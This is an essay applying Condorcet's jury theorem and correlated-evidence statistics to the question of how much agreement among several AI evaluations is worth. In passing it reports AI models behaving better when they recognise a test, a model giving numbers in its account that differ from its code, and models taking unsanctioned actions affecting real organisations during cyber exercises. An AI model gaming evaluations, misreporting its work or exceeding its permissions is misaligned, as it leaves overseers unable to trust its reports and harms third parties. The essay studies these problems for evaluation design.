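# Correlated witnesses, shared evidence and agreement among AI evaluations

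## What independent agreement is worth

When several witnesses tell the same story, their agreement is evidence that the story is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to agree if the story were false. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, at first for juries and courts, and their theory is now relevant to testing artificial intelligence. Several organisations may examine the same AI model before its release and publish their findings, and most readers can only compare the reports.

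Developers collect many of these findings in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for others. The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through that card section by section, including an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a report by the research organisation METR, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

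These reports do not all address the same question. METR (2026) examined whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, which is a question about ability. A reassuring answer to that question is not evidence that the model behaves well, so it does not belong in a count of reports of good behaviour.

In a simpler case, four evaluators test one AI model, and each reports that it behaves well. The model is either sound, meaning it behaves as well as they say, or faulty, meaning it does not. How much does the fourth report add, compared with the first?

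### Likelihood ratios

A favourable report is evidence that the model is sound only if a sound model was more likely than a faulty one to receive it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the model is sound, divided by its probability if the model is faulty. In a murder mystery example from Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% if he were the killer, and Mrs White with probability 5% if she were. The knife therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of Plum, and a detective should multiply the odds on Plum against White by 5, whatever they were before.

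Suppose that each of the four evaluators reports favourably with probability 0.9 if the model is sound and 0.3 if it is faulty. A favourable report on a faulty model is a false pass, so the false-pass rate is 0.3. One favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the reports are independent in a sense explained below, their ratios multiply, and four favourable reports multiply the odds that the model is sound by 3⁴ = 81. The final odds also depend on the odds the reader assigned before seeing the reports.

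| Favourable reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a sound model, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 14% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 32% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 59% |
| 4 | 81 | 99% | 81% |

The fourth report multiplies the odds by the same factor as the first, but it may raise the probability by fewer or more percentage points. The reader who started at 50% gains 25 points from the first report and about 2 from the fourth, while the sceptic who started at 5% gains about 9 from the first and 22 from the fourth.

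With these numbers, an unfavourable report lowers the odds by a larger factor than a favourable one raises them. It has probability 0.1 if the model is sound and 0.7 if it is faulty, so it divides the odds by 7. Three favourable reports and one unfavourable one multiply the odds by 27/7, or a little under 4, which is not much more than a single favourable report does.

The multiplication depends on conditional independence. Once we know that the model is sound, or that it is faulty, learning one report must not change the probability of another. A sound model then gets four favourable reports with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a faulty model gets them with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. The ratio is about 81, and it is large mainly because 0.0081 is so small. Anyone who multiplies the odds by 81 is therefore assuming that a faulty model would get favourable reports from all four evaluators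 less than 1% of the time.

At the opposite extreme, three of the evaluators might repeat the verdict of the fourth. The probability of four favourable reports would then be 0.3 for a faulty model and 0.9 for a sound one, so the four reports together would multiply the odds that the model is sound by 3.

Conditionally independent reports from competent evaluators will still look related to a reader who is in doubt about the model. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain why in *Independent Opinions?* using two competent jurors. If one juror thinks the defendant guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the other juror is more likely to think so too. In the example above, a reader who starts at even odds should expect any one evaluator to report favourably with probability 0.6. After one favourable report, the probability that the next is favourable rises to 0.75. This dependence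 comes entirely from the truth about the model and does no harm, unlike dependence that remains once the truth is fixed.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting many judges over one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. His 1785 essay, usually called the *Essai*, applied probability theory to majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett call it a pioneering work in the use of probability theory to understand social issues. Condorcet did not write in the style of modern mathematics, and the usual statement of his theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), is a later reconstruction.

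Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same competence, or probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows (through odd numbers, so that there are no ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

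If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.784. Adding two voters to the first corrects the result when the first is wrong and both new voters are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. It makes the result wrong when the first is right and both new voters are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. The net gain is 0.084. Adding two voters also helps larger odd-numbered groups. The new votes can change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote, and they are then more likely to correct an error than to introduce one, as long as each voter is right more than half the time. With eleven voters, the majority is right with probability about 0.92.

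The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers: the proportion of correct votes settles towards 0.7 as the group grows. The majority is wrong only if that proportion falls below 0.5. With eleven voters, the proportion typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.14 (one standard deviation), so a drop of 0.2 is not unusual. With 101 voters, the typical deviation is under 0.05, and the probability of a wrong majority is less than 1 in 10,000. If each voter's competence is below one half, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Even with eleven voters, a competence of 0.3 produces a correct majority only about 8% of the time.

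The theorem applies directly to evaluators. An evaluator with a false-pass rate of 0.3 is right about faulty models with probability 0.7. If eleven such evaluators err independently, a majority of them would pass a faulty model about 8% of the time.

The figure of 0.92 is a majority's reliability averaged over all the ways the vote could fall, but how much a particular vote should persuade someone who has seen the count depends on the split. Suppose that eleven independent evaluators are each right with probability 0.7, whether a model is sound or faulty. Each vote for "sound" then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for "faulty" divides them by the same amount. A six-to-five split for "sound" multiplies the odds by only 7/3, the same as one evaluator's vote. A unanimous vote for "sound" multiplies them by about 11,000. Independence matters most when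 the panel is unanimous, because nearly all of that 11,000 comes from assuming it.

### Common causes

If evaluators work in different buildings, never speak to each other and keep their findings secret until publication, none of them influences another, so they are causally independent. Their reports may still be probabilistically dependent, and both multiplying likelihood ratios and applying Condorcet's theorem require probabilistic independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence as a tempting mistake.

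Reports can be correlated even when the witnesses do not influence each other, because they can have common causes, factors that influence two or more of the reports. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the weather as an example. Suppose that sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant, and that the jurors vote in secret and have no effect on each other. Even for someone who knows whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote for innocence makes it more probable that the sun is out, and so more probable that the next juror will vote the same way.

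Weather is only one kind of common cause. Jurors also hear the same witnesses and share a language and concepts that shape how they interpret the evidence. The resulting correlations are usually positive, so jurors tend to make errors together. The general principle, named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that phenomena that do not affect each other are independent once one conditions on all their common causes. Conditioning on the truth alone is enough only when the truth is their only common cause. Later jury theorems allow for this kind of dependence between voters, and their conclusions are less optimistic than Condorcet's.

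Running new tests does not always produce independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a group of doctors who each perform a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Something in the patient's physiology might interfere with every test, even if the doctors share no data and perhaps no equipment, and then ten negative results would mean little more than one.

### What evaluations of one model can have in common

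To test an AI model's behaviour, someone writes scenarios in which the model might do something wrong. The model works through them in a test environment, the software and simulated surroundings that the evaluator sets up, and a transcript records what it does. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model (called a judge), scores the transcript. Someone then interprets the scores and writes a report. Separate teams can share any of these parts, and a defect in a shared part can produce the same false pass in every report that relies on it.

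If evaluators share a set of scenarios that never triggers a fault, they will all miss it and report favourably. Evaluators also have practical reasons to build on each other's work. UK AISI, for example, built its simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company on Petri, an open-source testing framework from Anthropic. Two teams that use the same framework may still write quite different scenarios, but they share some of the underlying software.

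A fault in the test environment can also affect many tests at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' computer systems. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. More evaluations from that partner would have produced more transcripts but no independent check on the set-up.

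The tested model's behaviour corresponds to the patient's physiology, and it is probably the hardest part to make independent, because every evaluator faces the same model. If the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call test recognition or evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result, evaluators who wrote their scenarios and chose their graders separately may all record the same good conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, 57% against 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

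If those rates are taken at face value, an evaluator who watched ten independent runs would miss the cheating altogether about 2% of the time at the higher rate and about 48% of the time at the lower one. The shift would affect every evaluator whose test the model recognised, all at once.

It is less clear how often this happens in real audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of the automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognising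 the test made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. In one round of testing, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research by any of the models, and it also cautioned about increasing evaluation awareness.

Graders also introduce shared errors. Anthropic used Claude to search for further incidents in 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and Claude could miss the same kinds of incident in all of them. People can be misled too. When peralice skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader at first seemed wrong, because Fable 5.2's account of its own solutions looked honest. Closer reading showed that the model had given numbers different from those in its code. Any grader who trusts the tested model's account of what it did can make the same mistake.

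That leaves interpretation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's reasoning, working only from the company's internal report. They could catch a bad inference in the report, but they had no separate access to the facts. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

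Evaluators can also agree on findings but interpret them differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI published its own report alongside it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the explanation, both bodies would have seen better behaviour whether or not the newer models had become any safer.

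## Why shared evidence limits a jury's reliability

All members of a criminal jury are shown the same witnesses and exhibits, so enlarging the jury adds people to interpret the evidence without adding any evidence. Condorcet's theorem does not account for this. It implies that a large enough jury will almost never reach the wrong verdict, even though everything presented in court might point to an innocent person. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a jury that can be only as reliable as the evidence presented to it.

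In their example, a gust of wind carries a hair from an innocent person to the scene of a crime, and the jurors wrongly conclude that its owner must have been there. Adding jurors would not help, because they would all see the same hair. Condorcet's conclusion would be reasonable if each juror viewed the scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, and if the supply of independent clues never ran out. Most legal systems instead require jurors to ignore anything they have learned outside the courtroom. Many committees and expert panels also work from a single body of evidence, as did the outside reviewers who assessed Anthropic's reasoning from its own internal report. The same is true of any group of graders who score the same transcripts.

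### The world, the evidence and the votes

In the model, the state of the world, which is the defendant's guilt or innocence, influences the body of evidence, and the evidence influences each juror's vote. The evidence includes everything the jurors are exposed to, from testimony to whether the defendant looks relaxed or stressed. The state of the world affects the votes only through the evidence, and the votes do not affect each other.

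Dietrich and List represent the jurors' votes and the evidence they share as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. Reichenbach's principle then implies that the votes are independent of one another once the evidence is fixed.

Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' votes do not depend on whether the defendant is guilty. An innocent defendant facing damning evidence has the same chance of conviction as a guilty one facing the same evidence.

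If we fix only whether the defendant is guilty, the jurors' votes are dependent because they rest on the same evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption of independence, the ten errors would not help predict the eleventh vote.

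Dietrich and List also separate two ways a verdict can go wrong. They imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. The evidence is misleading if even this observer would vote for the wrong verdict. Ordinary jurors may also misread the evidence. Dietrich and List assume that each juror has a probability above one half of agreeing with the ideal observer. We can call this probability the juror's reading accuracy. It can vary with the case, from perhaps 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming to 0.55 when it is confusing.

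### The ceiling

Suppose the evidence misleads with probability 0.1, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A juror can reach the right verdict by reading good evidence correctly (probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or by misreading misleading evidence (probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so each juror is right with probability 0.66.

The same reasoning applies to a majority. Let M be the probability that most of the jurors read the evidence as the ideal observer would. The jurors read it independently of one another, so Condorcet's theorem applies to M, which rises towards 1 as the jury grows. The majority's verdict is then right with probability

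0.9 × M + 0.1 × (1 − M) = 0.1 + 0.8 × M.

With eleven jurors, M is about 0.92, so the majority is right with probability about 0.84. Since M cannot exceed 1, adding jurors can never raise this probability above 0.9. In general, as a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The table compares this jury with one whose members are equally good individually but err independently.

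| Jurors | Independent jurors, each right with probability 0.66 | Jurors who share evidence that misleads with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.90 |

With three members, the two juries perform almost equally well. With 101 members, the independent jury makes fewer than one error in a thousand cases, while the other still makes one in ten. A good record from small panels is therefore little reason to trust large ones.

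For the observer who watched ten jurors get it wrong, the probability that the next juror will be wrong is 0.34 before any votes. It rises to 0.38 after one wrong vote and to about 0.70 after ten, because by then the observer is almost certain that the evidence is misleading.

More evidence can raise the limit on a jury's reliability. Suppose a very large jury splits into three equal groups, and each group studies a separate body of evidence that misleads with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The jury's majority is right if at least two of the three bodies of evidence are not misleading, which has probability 0.972. With five groups, the probability is 0.991.

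The ceiling can differ between the two verdicts, because evidence may mislead more often when the defendant is guilty than when they are innocent. This seems likely in AI testing. A sound model should rarely produce incriminating transcripts, but a faulty one might often produce clean ones, especially if it can detect that it is being tested. If a faulty model produces misleadingly clean transcripts 30% of the time, a majority of graders working from them will give it a false pass at least 30% of the time, however many graders there are. The same limit applies to what a reader can conclude from a verdict. Dietrich and List point out that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

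### The dilemma between independence and competence

Jurors share more than evidence. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The advisers are not allowed to talk to each other, and the government adopts the majority view. They could still all be wrong, because public data might make the banks look healthier than they are, or because the advisers might all rely on the same mistaken theory about how financial risks are related.

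Holding all the common causes of the votes fixed makes it plausible that the votes are independent, but it also makes Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than not, harder to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann call what is held fixed the decision problem, meaning the truth together with all the circumstances the voters share. The assumption must now hold for every decision problem, including those in which the data are misleading and the standard theory is false, like the one on which most economists did badly in 2008.

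The same dilemma arises for the jury with a reading accuracy of 0.7. If we fix only the truth, each juror is right with probability 0.66, which is high enough for Condorcet's theorem, but the votes are dependent. If we also fix the evidence, the votes become independent, but in one case out of ten each juror is right with probability only 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a choice of reference class. People may be competent across all questions of guilt and innocence, yet incompetent across the cases in which lying witnesses seem honest. Independence and competence are logically compatible, and both would hold if shared circumstances never misled anyone, but that is rarely the case in realistic decisions.

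Condorcet's jury theorem can fail even when voters are more likely to be right than wrong on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, or 74% overall. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right about an easy problem but increasingly likely to be wrong about a difficult one. With 10,001 voters, the majority gets only about 2% of the difficult problems right, so it is right about 51% of the time overall, less often than a single voter.

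They solve this by assuming instead that voters have a tendency to competence. Roughly, this means that voters face easy problems at least as often as correspondingly hard ones. Problems on which each voter is right with probability 0.6 must be at least as common as those on which the probability is 0.4, and the same holds for 0.7 and 0.3 and every other pair equally far above and below one half. The 0.99 and 0.49 example fails this test because it has no problems at 0.51 to balance those at 0.49.

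The resulting theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, assumes that votes are independent given the decision problem, that voters have a tendency to competence, and that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. It has two conclusions. Larger majorities (again through odd numbers) are at least as reliable as smaller ones. And as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches

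P(competence above ½) + ½ × P(competence exactly ½),

where each P is the probability of meeting a problem of that kind. If the economists face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, the limit is 0.8.

Larger groups do better under this assumption because good evidence is more common than misleading evidence. In our jury, going from one juror to three raises the majority's reliability by 0.084 when the evidence is good and lowers it by the same amount when the evidence is misleading. The evidence is good with probability 0.9 and misleading with probability 0.1, so the net gain is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.084, or about 0.07.

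This theorem also covers shared blind spots, which Dietrich and List's model excludes by requiring jurors to be better than chance at reading every body of evidence. Suppose that the evidence is good in 90% of cases, but that in 15% of all cases a mistaken assumption leads most jurors to misread good evidence. The limit on the jury's reliability is then 75%, even though an ideal observer would be right 90% of the time. Graders who all trust a model's own account of its work share such a blind spot.

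In Condorcet's framework, discussion among voters may make them more competent but usually makes them less independent, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat discussion as part of the decision problem, so it no longer threatens independence. Its value then depends on whether it turns difficult problems into easy ones. It usually should, but it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people adopt an opinion because others hold it.

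### Opinion leaders

Voters can also be correlated because they copy someone. The standard model comes from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989). An opinion leader, who does not vote, is right with probability p. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently, and is then also right with probability p. The leader could be a person or another outside influence, such as a published test result that several evaluators defer to.

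If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π) × p. As long as this is above one half, a large enough majority will overrule the leader's mistakes. Solving for π gives the condition

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.7, the threshold is 0.286. Below it, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Above it, the majority in a large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so it is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single voter.

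Copying makes the majority less reliable even below the threshold. If each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2, each is right with probability 0.76 when the leader is right and 0.56 when the leader is wrong. A majority of eleven is then right with probability 0.88, compared with 0.92 if nobody copies. With 101 voters, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if nobody copies.

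These figures assume that the leader is no more reliable than the voters. The philosopher David Estlund showed in 1994 that an opinion leader can sometimes make the majority more reliable. If the leader in this example is right with probability 0.9, the majority of eleven is right with probability 0.94, which is higher than for eleven independent voters.

Unlike jurors, voters who ignore the opinion leader have their own independent access to the truth. We can rewrite the jury example as an opinion-leader model in which the evidence is a leader that is right with probability 0.9, and each juror copies it with probability 0.4 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The juror then agrees with the evidence with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, as before. For coin-tossers, p is 0.5 and the copying threshold is zero, so any amount of copying prevents the group from becoming infallible.

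It is hard to observe directly how often voters copy a leader, but one can estimate how often their errors coincide. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, September 2026) converts the copying rate into an error correlation. The covariance of two voters is the probability that both are right, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote gives the correlation. If voters copy the leader with probability π, and the leader and voters are each right with probability p, the covariance is π² × p × (1 − p) and the error correlation is π². Voters who copy 20% of the time have an error correlation of only 0.04. For p = 0.7, the copying threshold of 0.286 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08.

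Karge also considers leaders and voters of different competence. If the leader is right with probability q, the covariance between two voters is π² × q × (1 − q), whatever their competence. The correlation depends on their competence, so it can differ from pair to pair, and Karge sets a limit on the largest correlation. The method also gives guarantees for groups of a particular size, though these can be weak. In one example, when 100 fairly competent voters choose among five options and copy a leader only 10% of the time, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.48, though the true probability may be higher.

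The conversion is valid only if the correlation comes from an opinion leader of this kind. Suppose that jurors with a reading accuracy of 0.7 share evidence that misleads with probability 0.05. Each juror is right with probability 0.68, and the error correlation is 0.035. Voters with the same competence would have the same error correlation if they copied an equally competent leader about 19% of the time. This is well below their threshold of 26%, so the majority in a large group of these voters would almost always be right. But the reliability of the jury that shares evidence can never exceed 0.95, however many jurors it has.

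The two groups have the same competence and the same correlation between pairs, but their reliability approaches different limits as they grow. Each voter is still right with probability 0.55 when the leader is wrong, whereas each juror is right with probability 0.3 when the evidence is misleading. A measured correlation between pairs of evaluators therefore does not determine how reliable a large panel of them could become. We would also need to know how accurate each evaluator is when their common source fails.

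### When correlated crowds still find the truth

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority of a large group can converge on the truth even when votes are correlated, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this result to many voting rules and to questions with more than two answers. The main condition is that the average covariance across all pairs of voters becomes small as the group grows.

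This condition allows some voters to be strongly correlated. Suppose that everyone's errors are correlated with those of ten friends and nobody else. In a group of 1,001 people, each person is paired with 1,000 others, so only 1% of pairs are correlated. In a group of 100,001, only 0.01% are. As the group grows, the average covariance shrinks towards zero, and the errors of different circles of friends tend to cancel out. Pivato proves convergence for voters in social networks that are not too densely connected. Convergence also holds in a model of deliberation where people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of others, as long as nobody is too influential.

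A fixed shared source violates the condition. In the jury whose evidence misleads with probability 0.1, two jurors are both right with probability 0.45. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.66², or about 0.436. The covariance is therefore about 0.014. This is small, but it is the same for every pair, so the average is still about 0.014 with a million jurors. Dividing the jurors among several independent bodies of evidence lowers the average, but it approaches zero only if the number of bodies of evidence keeps growing with the jury. Pivato accepts Dietrich and List's conclusion that a huge population relying on a few unreliable sources can be no more reliable than those sources.

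A majority can converge on the truth even when the voters violate the condition. For example, voters who copy an opinion leader 20% of the time also have a constant covariance, but their majority still converges on the truth if p is 0.7.

Besides low covariance, Pivato requires that each voter's expected vote point to the right answer. In a vote between two options, each voter must be right more often than not. Suppose that every evaluator uses a test that can never detect a certain fault. All of them will pass every model with that fault. The covariance among their verdicts on these models is zero because the verdicts never vary, but adding more evaluators with the same test would not correct the error.

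In later work, from 1993, Ladha reached a more modest conclusion that does apply to juries with shared evidence. He considered interchangeable voters, for whom the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many are right. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proved that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if chance first set a single level of competence for everyone, and the voters then judged independently at that level. Ladha proved that, for certain distributions of this level, a majority is at least as reliable as one voter. In our jury the level is 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 with probability 0.1. Ladha's conditions do not allow a distribution with just these two values, but Dietrich and Spiekermann's more general version does, and it gives the same ceiling of 0.9.

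Ladha and Sven Berg also studied opinions that spread by contagion. Their model can be pictured as an urn that starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another ball of the same kind, so early votes have a lasting influence on later ones. A single voter is right with probability 0.67 and a majority of three with probability 0.70, but the probability that the majority is right never rises above 0.75, however many people vote.

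## Counting correlated reports as fewer independent ones

One way to allow for correlated errors is to count several reports as a smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number, called the effective number of votes, is how many independent reports would give an average as precise as that of the correlated reports. It depends only on the number of reports and the correlation between their errors. It is an accurate guide to the precision of an average, but it can be a very poor guide to how much evidence a unanimous verdict provides.

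### Deriving the effective number

Suppose that k evaluators each estimate how often a model misbehaves. Each estimate differs from the true rate by an error that averages zero and has variance v, where the variance is the average squared error. Every pair of errors has correlation r, so the covariance of each pair is r × v. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

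variance of the sum = kv + k(k − 1)rv = kv × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The average is the sum divided by k, and dividing by k divides the variance by k²:

variance of the average = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. The two averages are equally precise when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the effective number of votes.

The variance of the average can also be written as rv + (1 − r)v/k. When r is positive, we can picture each error as the sum of a part that all the evaluators share, with variance rv, and a part specific to that evaluator. Averaging more estimates shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. The variance therefore never falls below rv, and the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

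With r = 0.25, four reports count as 2.3 independent ones, twenty count as 3.5, and no number of reports counts as more than 4.

| Reports | r = 0.05 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The formula comes from survey sampling. Interviewers often save travel by questioning several people in the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. This clustering inflates the variance of a survey's results by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of people questioned in each village and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Lynn and Gabler credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If b is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the variance nearly doubles, and twenty interviews provide about as much information as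 ten independent ones. The formula requires every cluster to have the same number of observations.

The correlation need not be the same for every pair. Kish's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975) uses the average correlation across all pairs in the same derivation, which requires only that the variances be equal. Kish and colleagues called this average "roh" instead of "rho" as a reminder that it was calculated from the data.

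### What another correlated source is worth

Decision theorists reached the same formula while studying expert opinion. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, showed how to combine the opinions of experts whose errors are correlated, and found that the result was quite sensitive to the strength of the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, then asked how much such experts can tell a decision-maker, focusing on jointly normal errors. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how uncertain the decision-maker would remain after consulting a group of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty.

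Clemen and Winkler found that the number of independent sources equivalent to a set of dependent ones has an upper bound, which tends to be "remarkably low". They also studied the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it. When sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number of them may be worth considerably less than knowing the truth.

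Suppose that, before any reports arrive, a decision-maker's uncertainty about the rate of misbehaviour has the same variance as the error in one report, and that the loss from a wrong estimate is proportional to its squared error. Reports with an effective number n then reduce the expected loss by a fraction n/(n + 1), so one report reduces it by 50%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, four reports reduce it by 70%, twenty reduce it by 78%, and no number of reports reduces it by more than 80%. Four independent reports would reduce it by 80%, and twenty by 95%.

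This is a reason not to consult many experts, though *Why Are Experts Correlated?* points out that agreement between judges varies considerably from field to field.

The general version of the calculation, in which some sources are more precise than others, can give strange answers. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little, and shows that the formula breaks down as the errors come close to determining one another exactly. If one evaluator's error were always exactly twice another's, doubling the better estimate and subtracting the worse one would cancel the errors and leave the truth, so two perfectly correlated sources would provide perfect information. Few people would trust that result, because it requires knowing the relation between the errors almost exactly.

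### Ten tests that all pass a faulty model

The same formula applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. If we count a false pass as 1 and a correct rejection as 0, the average is the proportion of tests that a faulty model passes. The effective number describes how precise that proportion is, but not how often a majority is wrong. In the earlier example of voters who copy an opinion leader 20% of the time, the error correlation is 0.04, so they count as at most 25 independent voters, however many there are. The majority vote of a large enough group is still almost certain to be right, because the leader's mistakes lower the proportion of correct votes without pushing it below one half.

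The effective number also does not determine how often all the tests will err together, which is what matters when every report is favourable. Suppose ten tests each pass a faulty model with probability 0.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The effective number is 10/3.25, or about 3.1. Any two tests both pass a faulty model with probability 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. At least two quite different situations fit these figures.

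In the first, the correlation comes from a defect in something all the tests rely on, which makes every result favourable whatever the model is like. The defect is present with probability 1/17, or about 0.059. Otherwise the tests err independently, each with probability 0.15. A single test then gives a false pass with probability 0.059 + 0.941 × 0.15 = 0.2, and two tests both do so with probability 0.059 + 0.941 × 0.15² = 0.08, as required. All ten pass a faulty model with probability 0.059 + 0.941 × 0.15¹⁰, which is about 0.059 because the last term is only about five in a billion.

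In the second situation, some faults are harder to detect than others. Each faulty model has its own miss rate, the probability that any one test passes it, and the tests err independently once that rate is fixed. The miss rate varies between models according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation it creates between two tests is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a = 0.6 and b = 2.4 gives the required mean of 0.2 and correlation of 0.25. About 43% of faulty models then have a miss rate below 0.1, and only about 0.2% have one above 0.9. The probability that all ten tests pass a faulty model is

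(0.6/3) × (1.6/4) × (2.6/5) × … × (9.6/12) ≈ 0.004.

Each factor is the probability that the next test passes a faulty model, given that all the earlier tests passed it. This probability starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 after one false pass, as it does with the shared failure. After three false passes it is 0.6, compared with 0.96 for the shared failure, where three false passes in a row are nearly always due to the defect.

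If sound models always pass, the likelihood ratio of a set of favourable reports is 1 divided by the probability that a faulty model gets them all.

| Tests, all favourable | Effective number | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a shared failure | Ratio with a beta-distributed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 125 | 16 | 24 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 625 | 17 | 40 |
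| 10 | 3.1 | 9.8 million | 17 | 250 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 95 trillion | 17 | 1,150 |

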